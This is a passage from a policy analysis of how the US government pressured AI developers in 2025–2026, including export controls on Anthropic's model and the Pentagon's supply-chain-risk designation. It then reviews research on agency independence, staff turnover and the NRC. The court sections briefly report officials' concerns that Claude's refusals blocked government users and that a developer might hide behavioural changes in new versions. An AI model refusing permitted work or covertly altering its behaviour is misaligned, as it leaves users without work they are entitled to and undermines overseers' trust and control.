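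Lutnick had also relied on the law about emerging technologies, which has its own procedure, though Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard, and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

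At the July hearing, Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", that the government had evaluated the risks itself, and that CAISI does this kind of assessment. CAISI may already have had relevant results under its testing agreement with Anthropic. But the letter came only about a day after Jassy's call, and there is no public assessment to check Kessler's account against.

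### The order as safety enforcement

Export controls worked faster than any other tool the federal government has used on a frontier model. Commerce acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, and within three weeks Anthropic had built a new safeguard and accepted new duties. The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI has moved far more slowly. If Fable had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, waiting for an ordinary investigation could have been disastrous.

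However, nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign spy, and the letter did not require Anthropic to keep Fable from Americans. The letter dealt with the safety problem only because Anthropic could not check everyone's nationality. With such checks, the company could have complied and left the faulty safeguard in place for most of its American users.

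It also took useful tools away from people who defend computer systems, as the signatories of the open letter complained. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's changes of course "not a win for security". The benefit to the public depends on how dangerous Amazon's technique was. If weaker models could do the same things, blocking the technique in Fable removed very little risk.

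The lack of a public standard is a bigger problem than the shutdown itself. Developers cannot tell from this case how serious a bypass must be for Commerce to act, or how good a repair must be for Commerce to lift an order. Anthropic has proposed a scale that scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic has an interest in the first criterion, because Amazon's finding would score low on it by Anthropic's own tests. Still, such a scale would give developers something to prepare for, and Commerce could write its own.

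The need for speed does not fully explain the missing standard either. Commerce also hurried out the bureau's November rule on remote access to AI chips, skipping the usual advance notice and comment period, but that rule is public, applies to every exporter and gives companies with pending sales 90 days to get licenses, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could similarly put models above some technical threshold into a temporary category on the public control list. Commerce could have stopped Fable with a private letter in June and then issued a public rule, as it has often done with chips.

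### Other developers since June

The government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, and on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the June 12 letter was purely a punishment for Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to the request, while by the administration's account Anthropic had turned one down, which could explain why only Anthropic received a legal order.

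Still, some officials had other grievances. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The government might have treated a more conciliatory rival with a similar safeguard differently, and nobody can rule that out without a published standard.

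No similar letter to another AI model developer appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that Commerce has not sent one, because the letters are private and a company might comply quietly. Officials have continued to warn companies. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other powers against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer that wants to decline the voluntary review now has to consider whether Commerce would respond with a letter.

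## How do contracts, chip licenses and ownership stakes give the White House leverage over AI firms?

The White House can press an AI firm through what the government buys, which exports it allows and which companies it funds. Officials can usually do this without a new rule, and courts review their decisions late, if at all. In the best-documented case, the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department was punishing a critic or dropping an unreliable supplier.

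### The contract terms in dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it by itself.

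In fall 2025 officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include that term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide how the military could use Claude than about what the military planned to do.

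Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

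### The posts and the designations

Trump responded on social media on February 27 by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this.

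Agencies complied within days, including two independent regulatory commissions, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Choosing office software is a small matter compared with regulating a company, but both commissions obeyed a social media post four months before *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened their members' claim to independence.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3 under two laws. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

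| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
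| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

Both designations are much narrower than Hegseth's post. Government lawyers told the California court that, under the 2010 law's designation, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even to write software for a military system under a general license, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

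Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then a court order had suspended most of the measures.

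### The ruling for Anthropic

In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law. In August, she ruled against the government on nearly all claims. She accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier, but objected to everything it had done beyond that.

The government's reasons came from a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government did not rebut this evidence but argued that Anthropic might hide a change in a future version. It conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models, but officials no longer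 trusted Anthropic.

Lin concluded that they had lost this trust largely because of what Anthropic said in public. Michael had written that the risk increased when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against speech, and the Fifth by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that openly insisting on a contract term does not make a company an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system.

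### The ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under the 2018 law. In April, it refused to suspend that designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war. In September, it ruled 2–1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

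Katsas reasoned that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had stopped government users more than once. It can do this without a hidden switch because it shapes each new version, and the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, from the news blog Bot Mutiny, 2026). Katsas also relied on a dispute over the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the use.

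Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it more work. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In the court's view, the late notice made no difference because Anthropic had since argued its case to the department and lost.

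Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that by "manipulate" Congress meant subversion by deception, because the word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that enforces a limit on how its product works can become a security risk if officials find the limit unreasonable. She did not decide the free speech question.

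### Can both rulings be right?

The two readings of the statutes can both be right, because "an adversary" in the older law is narrower than "any person" in the newer one. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. Henderson's argument about the newer law is still strong, since a word at the end of a list usually takes some of its meaning from the rest of the list. Kevin Frazier added in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind do not fit the majority's dictionary definitions.

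The disagreement about motive is harder to resolve because nobody can observe what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. He threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and made it depend on the contract term, which supports Katsas. But Michael's memo lists hostile publicity as a reason for the designation. The government also told Lin that it would have worried about hidden changes regardless of its contractual rights, so accepting the term might not have removed the risk it described.

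The two courts also judged different actions. A dispute over contract terms could explain why the department stopped using Claude in its own systems, but not why the president barred the rest of the government from using it or why Hegseth told every defense contractor to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The argument that the government was retaliating is much stronger for those two orders than for the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld.

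### Where the case stands

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case because it has overturned rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a prediction on.

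Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling too. Either dispute could reach the Supreme Court.

### Purchasing conditions on what models say

In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a company violated these principles and did not fix the problem, the company must pay to remove its model.

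That December, the White House budget office issued guidance that relies mainly on disclosure. Agencies are to ask developers for documents such as an acceptable use policy, a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and instructions for users, along with a way for users to report bad answers. Most large developers already publish much of this, so the direct cost is probably small. Developers do not have to hand over the model's weights.

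The order could still affect the public, because a developer may prefer to train one model for everyone instead of a separate one for federal customers. "Neutrality" is also vague enough to give officials a lot of discretion. A developer can be fairly sure that refusing to explain how to culture a virus isn't partisan, but it might be less sure about a safeguard against election misinformation, and might drop it to avoid an argument. There is no good public evidence yet of how often this has happened. A developer can bring a contract claim if it loses a contract, but it has nothing to challenge if it quietly changes its model to keep one.

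### Chip licenses for a share of revenue

The Commerce Department can require a license to export chips and attach terms to that license. In April 2025 it privately told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. That August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses.

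The legal basis for the payments was weak. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. Even if the administration called the payments voluntary, a company that would lose a large market by refusing has little choice. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation setting out the deal.

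In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, to China in return for a 25 percent share of the sales. The following month the administration turned that share into an import tariff. Its licensing rule required the chips to be tested in the United States, so those made in Taiwan had to enter the country on their way to China and were subject to the tariff. The tariff rests on a 1962 law about imports and national security, which is a much firmer legal basis than a private bargain. A court might still find that it is in effect an export tax.

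Courts have had little chance to examine these arrangements. The 2018 Act exempts most licensing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and a company that has just received a valuable license has no wish to sue. The payments also give the government a financial interest in sales that it restricts for security reasons. Any claim that this interest has influenced a particular license rests on inference.

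### The stake in Intel

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over Tan's ties to Chinese companies. Fifteen days later, after the two had met, Intel agreed to sell the government almost 10 percent of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. The money came from grants that Congress had funded through the CHIPS Act of 2022 and a related program. Intel had expected to receive those grants without giving up shares.

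The government took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters, so it has little formal control. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its foreign sales and limit its access to future grants. Shareholders whose stakes are diluted by such a deal would struggle to challenge it in court if the board approved it.

Intel, in which the government holds a stake, makes chips and does not build frontier models. A similar stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would create a sharper conflict of interest, because an official who ordered a costly delay to a release would reduce the value of the government's own shares. The government could also use its shares to press for more testing. The Intel deal is poor evidence for either outcome, because no federal AI safety rule applied to Intel.

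### Emergency production powers

In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Biden had used to make developers report on their models. The Act also lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders. A company that willfully refuses can face criminal penalties.

This probably would not have gotten Hegseth what he wanted. The Act clearly lets the military put its orders ahead of other customers' for products a company already sells. But Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's terms included the usage limits. Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards would go further and raise free speech questions that no court has decided.

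The threat suggests that Hegseth wanted the contract term and would try very different ways of getting it. Lin thought the threat contradicted the designation, because the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security. That slightly overstates the conflict, since a government can need a product and also worry that its maker will withhold it.

The table compares the levers. Its last column covers only review that a company could realistically obtain.

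| Lever | Legal basis | Who uses it | Cost to the company | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Procurement law; the July 2025 order | Agencies, guided by the White House | Federal sales | Contract claims and constitutional lawsuits |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | The 2010 and 2018 laws | The defense secretary; other agency heads under the 2018 law | Defense work and reputation | Courts, usually after it takes effect |
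| Chip licenses | Export Control Reform Act; tariff law | The president and the commerce secretary | 15 to 25 percent of the affected sales | Very little |
| Ownership stake | Grants under the CHIPS Act | The president and the commerce secretary | Shares, and some independence | Hard for anyone to obtain |
| Emergency production | Defense Production Act | The president, or officials acting for the president | Control over customers and perhaps terms | Courts, with a risk of prosecution for refusing |

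### Effects on safety

The White House's leverage has produced at least one safeguard that no law required. To end the June 2026 export controls, Anthropic added a filter to its Fable 5 model and promised the government early access to later models.

Government pressure has also removed some restrictions on military use of AI. Anthropic dropped most of its limits during negotiations with the Pentagon, before it was designated a supply-chain risk. Some of those limits may have done little for safety, so dropping them was not necessarily a loss. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the protections in that deal "safety theater" in a memo to employees, but he was describing a competitor at a bad time for his own company.

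The evidence that companies have become more cautious about speaking is weaker. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work at AI companies warned that the measures would discourage debate about catastrophic misuse. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicted that contractors would be more careful about publicizing disputes. These fears are reasonable, but none is an example of someone withholding a warning, and such examples would be hard to find even if they were common.

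Officials in a dispute with a company can also act against it in other ways, which makes each form of pressure stronger. During the contract dispute, Anthropic also faced the export order and an FTC investigation, and Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic. No public document shows that officials coordinated these actions, but a cautious executive at another developer might keep quiet without waiting for proof.

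The government's own need for AI models can make it less willing to use this leverage. By April 2026, according to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, and the White House was discussing further work with the company. An administration that depends on a model for cyber defense has a reason to be lenient with its developer, even if the developer's safeguards are poor.

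### The buyer's rights and their limits

The administration argues that the government, like any customer, may decide what to buy and on what terms. The Supreme Court said much the same in 1940. The argument is strongest for military work. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time for an exception to a usage limit. If that is accurate, officials had good reason to object, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

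Another argument, based on democracy, is that Congress and elected officials decide which weapons and surveillance methods are lawful, so a company that adds its own prohibitions is making public policy without having been elected. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN (2026)). Amodei had written that he agreed about military decisions, but he claimed the right to refuse to supply a product for uses he considered unsafe.

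Most of the government's arguments justify ending a contract, which Anthropic never opposed. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The department answered that it also had to keep Claude out of its contractors' products, where it does not choose the software. That is a fair argument for a rule about defense subcontracts, but not for stopping a civilian agency from using Claude to summarize documents.

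The constitutional objection is that officials may not use government business to punish speech, even if they could have refused that business for no reason. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not pressure private companies into cutting ties with a group because of its views. Hegseth's order to contractors looks very similar to that kind of pressure. Some conservatives also objected, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the designation "plain old bullying".

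The rule-of-law objection applies even when nobody's speech is at stake. As with the June export order, a company in a private bargain has to guess what officials want and cannot tell whether a rival got better terms. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves suppliers unsure which ordinary license terms might now count as a security risk. Defense work sometimes requires secrecy, but Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy was public from the start. The department could also have published the consequences of refusing it and applied them to every supplier.

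## What does evidence from other agencies show about political control and turnover?

Research on other federal agencies suggests that political control has drawbacks, but doesn't show how large they would be for AI safety. Agencies that Congress shielded from the president have tended to last longer, and programs under political appointees have scored a little worse than programs under career managers. But these studies measure agency survival, management and staff departures, and provide little evidence about whether the public was safer. Most also use data from before 2025, when the government began losing staff much faster than it had after earlier elections.

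### Do insulated agencies last longer?

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), political scientist David Lewis studied 423 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, the government had abolished or substantially reorganized 250 of them, or 59 percent. Lewis recorded which agencies had features that limit a president's influence and estimated how each feature was related to an agency's lifespan, controlling for its size, its function and the politics at the time of its creation.

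His main model has the form

ln(T) = μ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + σε

where T is the number of years an agency lasts, each x is 1 if the agency has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is random variation. Because the model predicts the logarithm of T, a feature with coefficient β multiplies the typical lifespan by e^β.

| Feature | Coefficient | Typical lifespan multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
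| Congress created the agency by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| The law limits how many leaders can come from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| The agency is exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| A board or commission runs the agency | −0.69 | 0.5 |

A new commission with the FTC's basic design would be created by statute and have fixed terms, party limits and several members. The coefficients for these features add up to 1.39, so the model predicts that the commission would last about four times as long as a similar agency with none of them.

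The estimate for fixed terms is the least certain. The true effect could range from slightly shortening an agency's life to nearly tripling it. *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president cut short an FTC commissioner's term but left the statute and the party limits in place. Lewis's results therefore give little reason to expect the ruling to shorten the FTC's life.

CAISI has none of the features that lengthen an agency's life. It also went through a change of party in the White House, and agencies were about 65 percent more likely to end in a given year if the party had changed since their creation. CAISI still counts as a survivor by Lewis's measure, under which a new name or a move to another department does not end an agency.

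It is also hard to tell whether the insulating features kept agencies alive. Congress may have insulated the agencies it cared about most and would have defended anyway. Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, but he had no measure of those policies, so he had to assume they stayed close.

### More than one kind of independence

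Jennifer Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2013; journal version 2015) looks beyond protection from dismissal. It combines 50 legal features of 321 agencies into two scores, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first reflects limits on whom the president can appoint and remove. The second reflects how freely an agency can make decisions without political review, for instance by going to court without the Justice Department or raising its own money.

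The Federal Reserve's board scores high on both measures, with 1.87 for its leaders and 3.82 for its decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration scores −0.79 for its leaders and 2.08 for its decisions. Its head has a five-year term but no protection from dismissal, while the agency can bypass White House review of its budget and of what it tells Congress about legislation. NASA is nearly the reverse, with 1.82 for its leaders and −0.12 for its decisions.

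*Slaughter* made the FTC's leaders less independent, while Trump's February 2025 order on independent agencies made the agency's decisions less independent by requiring it to submit draft rules to OIRA for review. Selin compared her scores of agency independence with a survey of nearly 2,400 federal executives and concluded that freedom from review affects how much influence the White House and Congress have over an agency's policy. The February order may therefore have mattered more than its smaller share of public attention suggests.

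High scores do not guarantee independent behavior. Selin gave the Securities and Exchange Commission 1.05 and 3.42, but noted that its policies followed the president's preferences after the 2008 financial crisis. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, similarly concluded from research on several countries that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. CAISI had no legal independence but had some in practice, at least until 2026.

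### Appointees and career managers

After Hurricane Katrina, critics blamed the government's poor response partly on the number of political appointees at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) looked for a general link between appointees and performance, using scores that George W. Bush's budget office had given to 614 federal programs. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with half based on results and the rest on the program's purpose, planning and management.

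Programs under career managers averaged about 70 points, compared with 64 under Senate-confirmed appointees. Appointees tended to run larger and more expensive programs, which may be harder to manage. After Lewis allowed for this and other differences, the gap was still 5 to 6 points, enough to move a program from the 90th percentile to the 95th.

Experience probably explains part of the gap. About 71 percent of the career managers had worked in the bureau before they ran it, compared with 25 percent of the Senate-confirmed appointees. The career managers had been in charge for 38 months on average, compared with 20 for the appointees. Both prior work in the bureau and time in charge were related to performance. The appointees had more private-sector experience and slightly more education, but neither was related to higher scores.

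Programs whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. This gap is weaker evidence for insulation than its size suggests, because such programs made up only 7 percent of the observations and may have differed in ways that Lewis could not measure.

White House officials helped assign the scores, and programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which suggests some political bias. Lewis argued that any bias would probably favor Bush's appointees, so the real gap between appointees and career managers might be larger. But when he replaced the numbers with the budget office's broad grades, such as "effective" and "adequate", he found no clear difference between the two groups.

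*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010) compared 1,016 programs and found lower performance scores under appointees who came from the campaign or the party than under other managers. By that standard, CAISI's recent directors, Collin Burns, Chris Fall and Arvind Raman, were not typical patronage appointments, since all three had scientific or technical backgrounds. The center's problem is closer to short tenure, because Fall left after three months.

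### How many people leave after an election?

In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2016; journal version 2021), Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis examined whether career staff leave when a new president arrives, as political appointees do. They followed 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding appointees and most civilians in the military departments.

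Most career staff stayed when a new president took office. Among the roughly 7,000 career members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top managers, the annual departure rate rose from about 7.7 percent to 9.3 percent in a president's first year, or about 110 additional departures. Supervisors were only slightly more likely to leave. Specialists and managers just below the top level were a little less likely to leave, perhaps because they hoped for the jobs that had opened above them.

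Senior staff left more often when the president disagreed with their agency's mission. Agencies were classified as liberal, moderate or conservative from a survey of experts, and disagreement meant a liberal agency under a Republican president or a conservative agency under a Democratic one. If such an agency was also a low priority for a new president, the estimated share of top career managers who left within three years rose from about 20 percent to 26 percent.

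Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, used records from 1997 to 2019 and found no political cycle in civil service departures. The two results are compatible, because a small effect among 7,000 executives would hardly show in a workforce of millions. The paper also found that when a purchasing officer's party did not match the president's, the officer's contracts had cost overruns about 8 percent above the average overrun. The researchers thought lower morale was a likelier explanation than deliberate resistance. Even so, the finding gives some support to presidents who suspect that some career staff work less well when the opposing party is in power.

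### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Staff losses since January 2025, including NIST's, have been much larger than those in the earlier studies. Those studies measured how people react to a new president under ordinary personnel policies, so they could not have predicted the effect of mass buyouts and a hiring freeze.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has begun to report the effects. At the Energy Department's office for cleaning up nuclear waste, 409 people left in fiscal year 2025, 312 of them through buyouts, according to E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup*. That left 856 employees, although the office had earlier estimated it needed more than 1,500.

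Some of those people will take a long time to replace. Weapons Complex Monitor (2026) quoted the GAO's finding that certain project directors at Hanford, a large cleanup site in Washington, need up to ten years to qualify fully. Officials there said that someone with two to five years' experience could still count as a new hire.

The best evidence that staff shortages can affect safety comes from the same office. The GAO reported in 2024 that shortages had contributed to missed inspections, fires and radiation leaks, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026). That report predates the 2025 departures, so it doesn't show their effects, but it suggests why losing more staff might be dangerous.

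In October 2026, the GAO also found that staff reductions had cut back oversight of nuclear material security at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that the agency had lost more staff than it had recently gained. Housing organizations told the GAO that they had more trouble reaching staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, Newhouse (2026) reported in *HUD's staffing cuts hurt certain housing services, watchdog finds*.

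Having fewer staff directly reduces oversight, but it may take years to learn whether accidents or thefts have also become more likely. These events are rare, so even years of records might not settle the question.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is probably the closest comparison for a future AI regulator. It licenses a complex technology whose failures are rare but can be catastrophic, and it depends on scientists and engineers who could earn more in the industry. Its statute gives its five members the same removal protection that the FTC's commissioners had.

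Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the small number of reactors built since the 1970s and directed it to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as the risks. The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reconsider its approach to radiation limits.

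Three weeks later, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned that summer. Trump later filled the empty seats, and all five commissioners testified to a House subcommittee in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*. By law, no more than three commissioners can belong to one party, so the NRC, unlike the FTC, still had members who could dissent.

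The NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, out of a workforce of somewhat under 3,000. GAO's *Nuclear Power* attributes most of the loss to voluntary retirements. Not all of the loss can be attributed to Trump's order, because the count starts six months before he took office and officials also described growing competition from industry.

In a September 2026 letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), lawmakers counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rewriting of its rules. They supported more efficient regulation but questioned whether the commission had studied how so many changes would together affect safety.

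Their main concern was the NRC's July proposal on radiation. Companies must currently keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. The proposal would replace this duty with fixed thresholds, let some workers' doses be averaged over several years, and let companies request higher limits for the public in certain circumstances. Supporters can argue that reducing very small doses costs a lot for little benefit. Scientists disagree about how harmful such doses are, so the proposal is not obviously unsafe. But the White House had asked for the rules to be reconsidered before the NRC's staff had made a case for doing so.

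In September the NRC also proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules to carry out the order, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October, according to an NRC release carried by Newsroom America. It lets applicants for commercial licenses use test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have sponsored.

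Licensing has become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled, but it had started a year before Trump's order. Congress had also told the NRC to work more efficiently in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) quotes an NRC official as saying that AI tools had shortened reviews. Presidential pressure probably helped, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the law and the AI tools.

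In *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, Acharya (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, made that argument in June 2026 and said that rising demand for electricity requires quicker decisions. His position is reasonable if the staff still decide whether a particular reactor is safe. No public evidence shows that the White House has dictated a safety decision on any reactor. But the NRC's recent history shows that a president can change a commission's rules, deadlines and membership within about 18 months. Most of these changes came before *Slaughter* removed the legal obstacle to firing commissioners.

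### What central banks can and can't show

Central banks provide the best-known evidence for independence. Elected politicians may want low interest rates before an election and leave their successors to deal with the inflation. Pond's *Biased politicians and independent agencies* gives this short-term focus as the reason people distrust political meddling in monetary policy. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation but no slower growth. Later studies with more countries and controls have found a weaker relationship.

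AI oversight also has immediate costs and later benefits, since delaying a model loses money right away and nobody sees the disasters that oversight prevents. But voters can judge a central bank by a monthly figure that almost everyone accepts. An AI regulator would have no similar measure of safety, so voters would find it harder to tell whether an independent regulator was doing well or was merely slow.

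### The case for presidential control

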